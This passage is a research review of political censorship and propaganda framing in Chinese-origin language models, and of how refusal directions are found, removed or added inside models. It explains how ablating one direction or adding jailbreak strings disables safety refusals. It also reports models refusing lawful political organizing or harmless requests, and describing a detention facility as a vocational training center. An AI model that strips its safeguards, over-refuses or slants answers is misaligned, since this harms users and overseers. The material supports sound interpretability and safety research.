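The model's scores on mathematics and science benchmarks barely fell. But the censorship spread to political topics other than Taiwan, and the model more often skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions. A Chinese starting model may pick up this behavior more easily than Llama would, so the exact numbers may not apply to other models.

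Rager and colleagues point out that their search cannot distinguish deliberate training from accidental generalization, so these results don't show that DeepSeek meant to censor Llama. A company that trains a model on R1's outputs could import the censorship without noticing it.

It is less clear how much of this censorship the distilled models picked up. Naseh and colleagues ran all six on their 10,030 prompts. The 70-billion-parameter model gave censored answers to 0.15% of them, and the others to between 0.25% and 0.30%. This conflicts with Rager and colleagues' topic search. Neither paper explains why, but their prompts were very different. Naseh and colleagues used mostly social media posts, while Rager and colleagues had the model write requests about topics it had named as sensitive. Running both sets of prompts under the same settings would help to resolve the conflict.

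### Refusals and false answers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 conversations. When they asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of the time, the other three Chinese models refused between 10% and 60%, and the GPT and Llama models refused no more than 2.8%.

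Even when models answered, many of their answers failed to convey the key facts at all. This was true of about 22% of the DeepSeek model's responses, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. Some answers from Chinese models disputed the question, for example by saying that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others avoided the point, such as one about internet censorship that never mentioned the Great Firewall. One model falsely described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese nuclear weapons scientist.

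The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not just worse in general. Pan and Xu think regulation is the likely cause, though they stress that their comparison cannot prove it. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, but it also had academic origins, which could explain its low refusal rate equally well.

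### Facts that the reasoning mentions and the answer drops

An ordinary chat model shows only its answer, so readers can't tell whether it left something out on purpose or never produced the information. R1 also shows its chain of thought, which Qiu and colleagues used to look for omissions. They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each of their 646 topics, split the name of the topic into keywords, and calculated

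relevance = 100 × (topic keywords in the answer) / (topic keywords in the chain of thought)

A score of zero means the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer did not. This happened for 72 topics, or about 11%. Most involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. It never happened for 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the 2023 Maui wildfires.

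With only 20 ordinary topics for comparison, R1 could drop the keywords on 11% of such topics and the sample would still contain no such case about one time in ten. The overall scores differed significantly between the sensitive and ordinary topics, which is better evidence. The measure is also crude. An answer can discuss a protest without repeating its name, and a slogan about Taiwan passes because it contains the word "Taiwan". This may partly explain why Qiu and colleagues found so much less censorship than Naseh and colleagues did.

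To see what was missing from R1's answers, Qiu and colleagues gave each of R1's chains of thought to DeepSeek-V3 and treated its reply as the answer R1 should have written. Compared with these replies, R1's answers more often lacked words such as "transparency", "government" and "data". On broad themes, R1's answers more often contained "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the Communist Party's newspaper. This evidence is weaker because R1 does not pass its reasoning to another model to write the answer, and V3 has its own style and censorship. Some of these differences may therefore have nothing to do with what R1 suppressed.

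This kind of omission is possible only when the chain of thought has content. In the censored answers that Naseh and colleagues collected from R1, the chain of thought was empty, as a later section discusses.

### Narrative steering

In *R1dacted*, 97.3% of R1's 10,030 censored answers were canned statements favorable to China, and 2.7% were refusals. When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, its answer was that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come.

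Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, measured this in smaller models by having people label the models' Chinese-language answers. An answer could get more than one label, so the percentages in a row can add up to more than 100%.

| Model | Accurate | Propaganda framing | Evasive | Wrong facts | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 3% | 94% | 12% | 22% | 0% |
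| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 34% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 88% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 34% | 9% | 59% | 19% | 0% |

GLM-4-9B was easily the most accurate of the four models, but it would have looked like the most censored if Frank had counted only refusals. Its results also show that a model from a Chinese company does not necessarily repeat the official line, even in Chinese.

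The distilled model in this table started out as an Alibaba model, so its propaganda framing could have come from Alibaba's training, DeepSeek's samples or both. The comparison with Llama is better evidence of what distillation adds, because Llama answered the questions before it was distilled.

These percentages come from 32 answers per model, which Frank labeled. The totals imply that the answers came from only 16 prompts, each run once normally and once with an unrelated change to the model's activations. With 16 independent prompts, a measured rate of 78% is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 95%. All 16 prompts were accusatory or provocative, so the results may not apply to neutral questions.

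### Asking in Chinese or in English

The language of a question can change the answer. Zhipu's reasoning model GLM-Z1-9B answered all 32 of Frank's English prompts about Chinese politics accurately and in detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship, even though it had the information to answer them.

The distilled R1 refused none of the English prompts and 2 of the 16 Chinese prompts (12.5%). The comparison isn't quite fair, because half of the English prompts used milder wording and none of the Chinese ones did.

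In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They gave nine open-weight models, seven of them Chinese, the same tasks in both languages, for a total of 21,708 trials. In most trials, the model had to describe a politically sensitive image. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.7, decided whether each response advanced the Chinese government's narrative.

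| Models | Government framing, English | Government framing, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7.1% | 18.7% |
| Other | 1.6% | 6.4% |

The effect is easier to compare in odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the rate of government framing. Switching from English to Chinese multiplied the odds by about 3.0 for the Chinese models and 4.2 for the others. After adjusting for the task and the models' origin, Yang and colleagues estimated an overall factor of 3.67.

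Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, which censorship training at Chinese companies can't explain. Part of the difference between languages probably comes from the Chinese text that all these models learn from, which state media and decades of censorship have shaped. That text is only part of the explanation, because Pan and Xu found that refusal rates differed much more between Chinese and other models than between languages within a model.

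R1 itself is more consistent across languages, but its censorship rate still varies. When Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. The English rate is 100% only because of how they chose the prompts, so these numbers don't show whether R1 is stricter in English or in Chinese.

### Requests to organize people

Political scientists have long found that Chinese censors tolerate some criticism of the government but act quickly against anything that could lead to collective action. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether Chinese models make the same distinction. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. They set each activity in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional country, changing only the place names and the word for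 the government.

When asked in English, four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, but only 24.0% of the same requests when set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% when set in a fictional country. Kimi, for instance, offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities.

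The models also refused more often when the user wanted to organize others, even in support of the government.

| Position | Expressing an opinion | Organizing others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% refused | 53.7% refused |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% refused | 65.7% refused |

Averaged over both positions, the models refused 32.6% of opinion requests and 59.7% of organizing requests. On matched requests with no political content, the refusal rate was only 8 percentage points higher for organizing, so the logistics of gathering people do not fully explain the increase.

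The models were also stricter than the censors they resemble, refusing 41.7% of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four correctly labeled such criticism as not organizing 95.2% of the time, so an inability to tell the difference doesn't explain the refusals. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify some of the requests.

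American models also treated China differently, refusing 22.9% of the requests set there and none of those set in the foreign democracy. General caution about politics in authoritarian countries may explain some of the Chinese models' pattern, though their refusal rates differed far more between the two settings. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the hosting platforms as refusals, so their results describe the services people use and not necessarily the model weights.

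In Chinese, the extra refusals for organizing were about the same as in English, but the gap in refusals between China and the foreign democracy was about 42 points smaller. This is partly because the models more often avoided the task without refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels or hedging heavily. They did this in 23% of their Chinese answers and 2% of their English ones. Counting these answers as unhelpful widened the gap, but it was still smaller than in English.

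### From refusal to steering

Alibaba's Qwen models seem to have moved from refusing political questions to answering them with the Chinese government's framing. Frank gave four of the models 16 Chinese prompts and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score the answers on a scale from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (government talking points that deny established facts).

| Model | Release | Refused | Steering score |
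|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6.2% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

The same models scored about 1 on matched questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shootings at Kent State University. The distilled R1 scored 3.54 on the Chinese prompts.

The drop in refusals is less certain than it looks, because 25% is only four answers out of 16. If Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-4B had the same true refusal rate, all four refusals would come from one of them about 10% of the time. Refusals also rose before they fell, and steering was already high in the oldest model. Frank counted two short scripts from Qwen3.5-9B as non-refusals, but Gemini tagged them as similar to refusals.

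Yang and colleagues found a similar shift with 2,412 trials per model, which makes it much harder to put down to chance.

| Model | Refusal | Government framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The newest model refuses about half as often as the oldest but does almost seven times as badly on framing. The models differ in size and design as well as in training, and all come from one company, so these results are not evidence of the same trend at DeepSeek. Yang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning switched off, so their results don't show how it would behave with a chain of thought.

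Answers that use the government's framing are easy to mistake for ordinary ones. One model described a column of tanks in Beijing as a military parade, and another response called a detention facility a vocational training center. A search for common refusal phrases caught 73% of the refusals in this study but only 4.6% of the answers with government framing. It would also have wrongly suggested that the models censor less in Chinese, where they refused slightly less often than in English (3.4% versus 4.9%) but used the government's framing far more.

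The amount of censorship also depends on the task. When Yang and colleagues named a sensitive subject in text and asked for an introduction, 36.5% of answers used government framing and 25.0% were refusals. When they showed a picture of the same subject and asked for a description, 9.8% used government framing and 1.4% were refusals.

### Small samples and unreliable judges

Steering is harder to measure than refusal because someone has to judge whether an answer is slanted. Frank's two human coders agreed perfectly on which answers were refusals, but less on which used propaganda framing (Cohen's kappa of 0.79) and much less on which were evasive (0.40). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

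AI judges can err in either direction. Gemini labeled 43 of 96 answers as evasive in the Chinese government's favor, but the human coder agreed with only 14 of those labels. Most of the 96 answers came from models whose activations Frank had altered. Gemini often treated incomplete answers as political ones. It also produced the steering scores, so Frank recommends using them to rank models, not as exact measurements. No human has checked the perfect 5.00 scores for Qwen3.5.

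Yang and colleagues had the opposite problem. They compared Claude's labels with the majority view of three human experts on 200 trials. When Claude flagged government framing, the experts agreed 86% of the time, but Claude caught only 44% of the cases that the experts found. Applying those rates to the 10.9% of all responses that Claude flagged gives a rough estimate of the true share:

10.9% × 0.86 / 0.44 ≈ 21%

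That is nearly twice the reported figure, but the experts often disagreed with each other about framing, and 200 trials are too few to correct the figure precisely.

The number of prompts can matter even more than the judge. Frank screened 46 models for political discrimination, meaning they censored questions about China more often than matched questions about the West. The effect seemed widespread with eight prompts of each kind, but most of it disappeared with 32.

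| Model | Gap with 8 prompts | Gap with 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | +88 points | +9 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | +75 points | −3 points |
| MiniMax | +61 points | 0 points |
| Baidu ERNIE | −50 points | +74 points |

Of the 38 models with usable results, 29 had gaps within 10 points of zero. Only four had gaps above 20 points: ERNIE, Qwen3-8B, a Meituan model and, surprisingly, Amazon's Nova.

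Frank attributes the changes to noise, since each of the eight prompts is worth 12.5 points, but chance alone can't explain the largest changes. A gap of 88 points means that Kimi K2 censored at least seven of the eight China prompts. If it generally censored 9% of such prompts, the probability of it censoring that many would be below one in a million. Probably either the first eight prompts were unusual or something changed in how Frank accessed or scored the models. A gap measured on so few prompts may depend more on the choice of prompts than on the model.

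## How researchers find a refusal direction and test it

Researchers look for a refusal direction to learn what inside a model produces refusals and how easily an edit could stop them, which counting the model's answers can't show. This is the direction in activation space that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. Finding it takes little more than averaging the model's activations for each group of requests and subtracting one average from the other. Interpreting the direction is harder, and some published conclusions have reversed when researchers used more prompts or different ones.

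### Computing, removing and adding a direction

Researchers start with two groups of prompts, usually harmful and harmless requests. They run the model on each prompt and record the activation at a chosen layer and token, often the last token before the answer begins. They then average each group and subtract, a method known as difference-in-means:

r = (mean activation for harmful prompts) − (mean activation for harmless prompts)

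Dividing r by its length gives v, a vector with the same direction and a length of 1. For any activation h, the dot product h·v measures how far h extends along v. Directional ablation subtracts that part and keeps the rest:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Activation steering adds a multiple of the direction instead, with a positive α pushing the model toward refusal and a negative one toward compliance:

h′ = h + αv

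Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two harmful prompts give the activations (5, 7) and (7, 3), and two harmless prompts give (2, 2) and (4, 0). The averages are (6, 5) and (3, 1), so

r = (6, 5) − (3, 1) = (3, 4)

length of r = √(3² + 4²) = 5

v = (3, 4) / 5 = (0.6, 0.8)

Now take a new harmful prompt with the activation h = (7, 6):

h·v = 7 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 9

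h′ = (7, 6) − 9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)

The result has no component along v, since 1.6 × 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.8 = 0. Information perpendicular to v is unchanged, since h and h′ both have a component of 2 along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6).

Researchers can steer a harmless prompt toward refusal by adding 5v = (3, 4) to its activation. This changes the activation from (4, 0) to (7, 4) and raises its component along v from 2.4 to 7.4, close to the average of 7.6 for harmful prompts. If v controls refusal, the model should now refuse the harmless prompt.

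Ablation sets an activation's component along v to 0, which is below the harmless prompts' average of 2.6 in this example. In tests on Qwen3-8B, Frank went further and subtracted at least twice the component, which would turn the 9 above into −9 or lower, reversing the signal instead of removing it.

### The evidence for a single direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. The models had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model.

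For each model, the researchers computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, at every layer and at each of the formatting tokens between the request and the answer. They then tested the candidates on 32 more prompts of each kind. They chose a direction that ended refusals when removed, caused refusals when added, and changed the model's other behavior as little as possible.

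The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Removing the direction greatly reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, which it described as potentially harmful.

Researchers can also make the change permanent by editing the model's weights, with equivalent results. Arditi and colleagues tested edited models on 159 HarmBench requests, with and without each model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation).

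| Edited model | Attack success with system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The Llama-2 results are an exception to the single-direction account. With Meta's safety instructions in the system prompt, the edited 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to very few requests, so something other than the removed direction was still preventing harmful answers. This offers little protection, because anyone who runs the model can leave those instructions out.

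The edit did little damage to general ability. For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to subjects models refuse to discuss.

Arditi and colleagues also linked the refusal direction to jailbreaks that work through the prompt alone. They tested one string, optimized to defeat refusals, on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. Adding the string to harmful requests cut the activations along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random text of the same length did not. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the added string.

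They describe their work as an existence proof and acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

### Sorting prompts by what the model does

Labels such as "harmful" describe the prompt, but a model may answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, therefore grouped prompts by how the model responded. They sampled the first few tokens of several answers and gave each prompt x a score:

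refusal(x) = Σ p(s | x) f(s)

Here p(s | x) is the probability of the opening s, and f(s) is 1 for a refusal, −1 for compliance and 0 if the opening is unclear. Prompts with stronger scores count for more in the averages. A single sampled answer would be less reliable than this score. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 answers for only 92.5% of prompts.

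Cyberey and Evans also changed the zero point. They measured each activation's component from h₀, the average activation for prompts with an uncertain outcome:

component = (h − h₀)·v

They tested eight instruction-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters. Steering toward compliance cut the average probability of refusal on JailbreakBench from 0.91 to 0.06 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.94 to 0.16 for Qwen-7B. When they only set the component to zero, the models refused about half the time.

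Arditi and colleagues also set a component to zero, but their models stopped refusing almost entirely. Much of this difference may come from where zero lies relative to the two groups. In the worked example, the midpoint between the groups is 5.1 along v, so setting an activation's component to 0 moves it well past neutral. The two methods differ in other ways too, but "removing" a direction doesn't always make the model indifferent.

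### One direction or several

Averaging finds one direction per layer and token, even if others would work as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues instead started from a random vector and used gradient descent to adjust it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The search also penalized side effects on harmless prompts.

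On models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, the resulting directions lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less on average than difference-in-means directions did. Some of the damage in earlier work therefore came from an imprecise direction, not from the loss of refusal itself.

The search also turned up whole regions of working directions. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N for which every combination

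λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

would control refusal. They found such "cones" with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When the researchers removed one, the other sometimes became weaker in later layers, because each layer transforms the activations in ways that don't preserve right angles. So they searched for directions that could each be removed without changing the others anywhere in the network, and again found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together prevented more refusals, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction.

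Having several directions could make refusal more robust if each can sustain it alone, or more fragile if refusal needs all of them. Wollschläger and colleagues found signs of both, since removing one direction ended many refusals and removing several ended more. They trained all their directions toward the same target answers, so their search may have missed mechanisms that work differently.

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat. These included refusals of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

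Adding almost any of the 11 directions still made the models refuse harmful and harmless requests alike, and the refusals differed mainly in wording. Removing directions gave much more varied results. On a mixed test set, removing a direction built from standard safety prompts stopped only 12.5% of Qwen's refusals and 1.8% of Gemma's, while removing one built from all 11 kinds stopped 87.1% and 81.1%. The paper's text describes the safety direction as more effective on safety refusals than these figures imply, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution.

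Joad and colleagues conclude that different refusals share a common core, with additional features for particular subjects and styles. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) also found that a single direction does not fully capture refusal in general. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, even five dimensions did not capture all of it.

A single direction can have many nonzero coordinates. In the worked example, v = (0.6, 0.8) uses both. *Refusal Steering* (2025) examined a vector that controls refusals in the reasoning model Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and took the spread of its size over many coordinates as evidence against a single direction. That spread doesn't show that refusal depends on several directions. To show that a behavior does, researchers have to remove one direction and find that part of the behavior remains.

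### Detecting harm and deciding to refuse

A direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts could reflect either the harm in the request or the model's upcoming refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by reading activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token before the answer. They studied Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

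Harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused made it possible to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. At the end of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last formatting token, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

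Both directions could make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test that would tell them apart. They asked the models whether a request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request tended to change the answer from "no" to "yes", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "no". This is good evidence that the refusal direction can make a model refuse without changing its assessment of the request.

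Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, using 50 to 400 examples. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal for those requests barely changed. They report similar results for the refusal signal, so it is unclear where in the model the training took effect.

However, when Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to classify harmful requests that the models had answered, it identified 93.9% of them as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. Some jailbreaks, especially those based on persuasion, also shifted the signal towards harmless.

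### Why a perfect probe can mean nothing

Researchers often support claims about what a model "knows" with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. Frank trained probes to separate 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 matched neutral ones. The probes reached 100% accuracy at every layer examined in all nine models.

The same method also reached 100% when separating food from technology in Qwen3-8B. It reached 100% from the third layer onward even after Frank randomly shuffled the political labels, which left no real difference to detect.

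This follows from the number of dimensions. Qwen3-8B's activations have 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe looks for 4,096 weights w that satisfy

Xw = y

where each of the 48 rows of X is one prompt's activation and y lists the labels. With 48 equations and 4,096 unknowns, there is almost always a solution, whatever the labels are.

Testing the probe on prompts it was not trained on removes this advantage. Accuracy with shuffled labels then fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, while accuracy with the real labels ranged from 73% to 100% across eight models.

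In a stricter test, Frank trained the probe on five topics and had it classify prompts about a sixth, so it could not succeed by learning each topic's vocabulary. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the probe averaged 93.8% accuracy, and its lowest score was 75%, on Xinjiang. Frank chose the best layer for each model after seeing the scores, which inflates some of them. For GLM-4-9B, accuracy was 94.8% at the best layer but averaged 78.8% over a range of layers fixed in advance. Each held-out topic also had only a few prompts. Even so, these results are much better evidence of a general political signal than the original 100%.

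### How many prompts a direction needs

A direction computed from too few prompts can be mostly noise. Suppose that each of an activation's d coordinates varies independently from prompt to prompt with standard deviation σ, and that the true averages of the two groups are a distance δ apart. With n prompts in each group, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions is roughly

δ / √(δ² + 2dσ²/n)

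If d = 4,096 and δ = 20σ, eight prompts per group give a similarity of about 0.53, and 120 give about 0.92. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so these figures only illustrate the effect of sample size.

Frank ran into this problem when testing whether models use similar directions for political topics and ordinary safety. The table shows the cosine similarity between the two directions, with the safety direction computed from eight prompt pairs and then from 120.

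| Model | 8 pairs | 120 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| GLM-4-9B | −0.11 | 0.93 |

In the larger sample, Yi's directions, which had appeared closely related, were nearly perpendicular, and GLM's, which had appeared unrelated, were nearly the same. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons.

The number of prompts only partly explains why Yi's similarity dropped from 0.83 to 0.06. When Frank drew random sets of eight pairs from the larger collection, the similarity had an interval only 0.10 wide, far too narrow to account for the drop. The original eight pairs probably differed in kind from the later ones, which covered more subjects. GLM's similarity also depended on the choice of political prompts, falling from 0.93 to 0.16 with a broader set (95% interval from −0.16 to 0.30).

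Refusal directions can be more stable than this. *RAS* (2026) computed them from five sets of prompts and found an average similarity of 0.94. A researcher comparing directions still needs to check that new prompts produce the same result, because a large sample of the wrong prompts can produce a precise but misleading one.

### Four levels of evidence

Frank ranks the evidence that a direction matters on four levels.

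| Evidence | Test | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | A probe sorts the prompts it learned from | Very little, because random labels may pass too |
| Held-out categories | The probe sorts prompts on a topic it has not seen | The activations carry a general signal |
| Intervention | Removing or adding the direction changes the answers | The direction can affect the behavior |
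| Failure analysis | Researchers examine what the edited model gets wrong | What else the direction carries |

Researchers need to compare an intervention with unrelated edits of similar size. In Frank's tests of political refusals, edits using sentiment, formality or random directions changed the refusal rate by at most 8.3 percentage points.

A successful intervention also doesn't show that the model uses the direction without one. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for text that would weaken one of their independent directions when added to a harmful prompt. With the text they found, the model gave harmful answers 36% of the time, so text input alone can affect at least that direction.

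An intervention can also change behaviors it wasn't meant to affect. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering vectors meant to control other behaviors can overlap with the refusal direction and make models easier to jailbreak. Removing the overlap consistently reduced their effect on safety.

Examining how a model's answers fail can reveal problems that a refusal count would miss. When Frank removed a political direction from Qwen3-8B, the model stopped refusing but often got facts wrong, so the edit had disrupted more than the decision to censor.

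### Does one removable direction make refusal shallow?

If removing one direction ends refusal and leaves other abilities intact, the refusal has a narrow control point. That makes it shallow in one of the five senses set out earlier, but is little evidence about the other four. Arditi and colleagues removed their direction at every layer and every token, so their result does not show that refusal is located in one layer or a few attention heads.

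The harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues found is another reason for caution. If a model can still detect harm after it stops refusing, safety training may have shaped more than its refusals. Or the model may have learned to recognize harm before safety training, and the training only linked that recognition to refusal. Here too, comparing the model with its base model would help distinguish the two possibilities.

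The training method affects how concentrated refusal is in particular layers of a model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests in three ways: imitating example answers, imitating answers that first reason about safety, and learning from pairs of better and worse answers. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal direction was strongest in the middle layers after training on example answers or answer pairs, but it grew gradually across the network after training on answers with safety reasoning.

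Spreading refusal over more layers did not make the models the hardest to jailbreak. On a set of WildJailbreak prompts, attacks on Llama succeeded 45.3% of the time after training on reasoning, which spread refusal more widely, and 21.8% of the time after training on pairs, which left it more concentrated. Training on pairs also used more safety examples, so the difference may not come from the method alone.

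Developers can also train a model to resist the removal of its refusal direction. According to *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026), earlier work found that training on longer refusals spreads the safety signal over many tokens and makes removing one direction much less effective. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a method that removes the refusal direction at random during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. The narrow control point in the 2024 models therefore results from how their developers trained them, and language models don't have to have one.

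## Where a reasoning model decides to refuse a harmful request

An ordinary chat model has to refuse or comply from its first words, because those words are part of the answer. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, so it could decide to refuse before the chain begins, during it, or when it starts the final answer. If the first few words of the reasoning determine the outcome, the rest of the chain gives little protection, however carefully the model seems to weigh the request.

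Two detailed studies of small models distilled from R1 seem to disagree about where in the reasoning the models decide whether to refuse. One found that the first sentence of the reasoning can determine whether the model refuses. The other found that a tendency to refuse lasts through most of the reasoning and disappears in the last few tokens.

### Does the chain of thought change the outcome?

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) examines four open-weight models. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, are distilled from R1. The third, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, was similarly distilled from a larger Qwen3 model. OpenAI trained the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, differently, using reinforcement learning and teaching it to recall written safety rules and reason about them before answering.

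The main dataset has 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five public benchmarks. GPT-OSS-20B refused most of them, so the researchers added 500 borderline prompts for their first experiment. For each prompt, a model wrote five chains of thought and then five final answers from each chain, up to 25 answers in all. A judge that saw only the prompt and the final answer gave each one a score:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

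The refusal rating is 1 if the model declined and 0 if it did not, and the other two ratings range from 0 to 1. An overall score of 0 therefore means the model refused or gave a useless answer, and a score of 1 means it complied fully and in detail.

If the chain of thought made no difference, answers from a single chain would vary as much as answers from different chains. The table compares the two, using the standard deviation of the scores averaged over all prompts.

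| Model | Mean score | Spread over all answers to a prompt | Spread with the chain of thought fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain cut the spread by 38% to 93%. Part of that drop comes from sample size, because a standard deviation computed from five answers tends to be smaller than one computed from 25. If a model complied with a prompt 10% of the time regardless of its reasoning, the expected standard deviation would be about 0.28 over 25 answers and 0.17 over five. That is a 38% drop, as large as Qwen3-8B's. For yes-or-no outcomes this effect can reach about 60%, so it cannot explain the 93% drop for GPT-OSS-20B, but it could account for much of the other drops.

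Individual prompts are better evidence. For some prompts, every answer from one chain was a refusal and every answer from another chain complied. If the chain made no difference and each answer had even odds of complying, five answers would agree with probability

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16

and all five chains would produce unanimous answers with probability (1/16)⁵, or about one in a million. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 prompts that fit this pattern, or came very close to it, in each of the two models they examined further. The chain of thought clearly determined the outcome for those prompts.

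The reasoning may also matter for other prompts. A model that refuses all 25 times could have settled on refusal before reasoning or reached it through reasoning in every chain, and this experiment cannot distinguish the two.

### When the first sentence settles the outcome

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in the chain the outcome becomes fixed, using 32 of these prompts for each of two models. They cut each chain after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model continue ten times from every cut. The model has in effect decided once nearly all the continuations from a cut end the same way.

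For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the spread of outcomes fell sharply near the beginning of the chain, often after a single sentence. The researchers then gave the model various opening sentences for its reasoning and sampled 15 continuations from each. The table shows the mean scores for one request, about identity theft, with five openings the model had written in earlier runs. It also shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the same openings.

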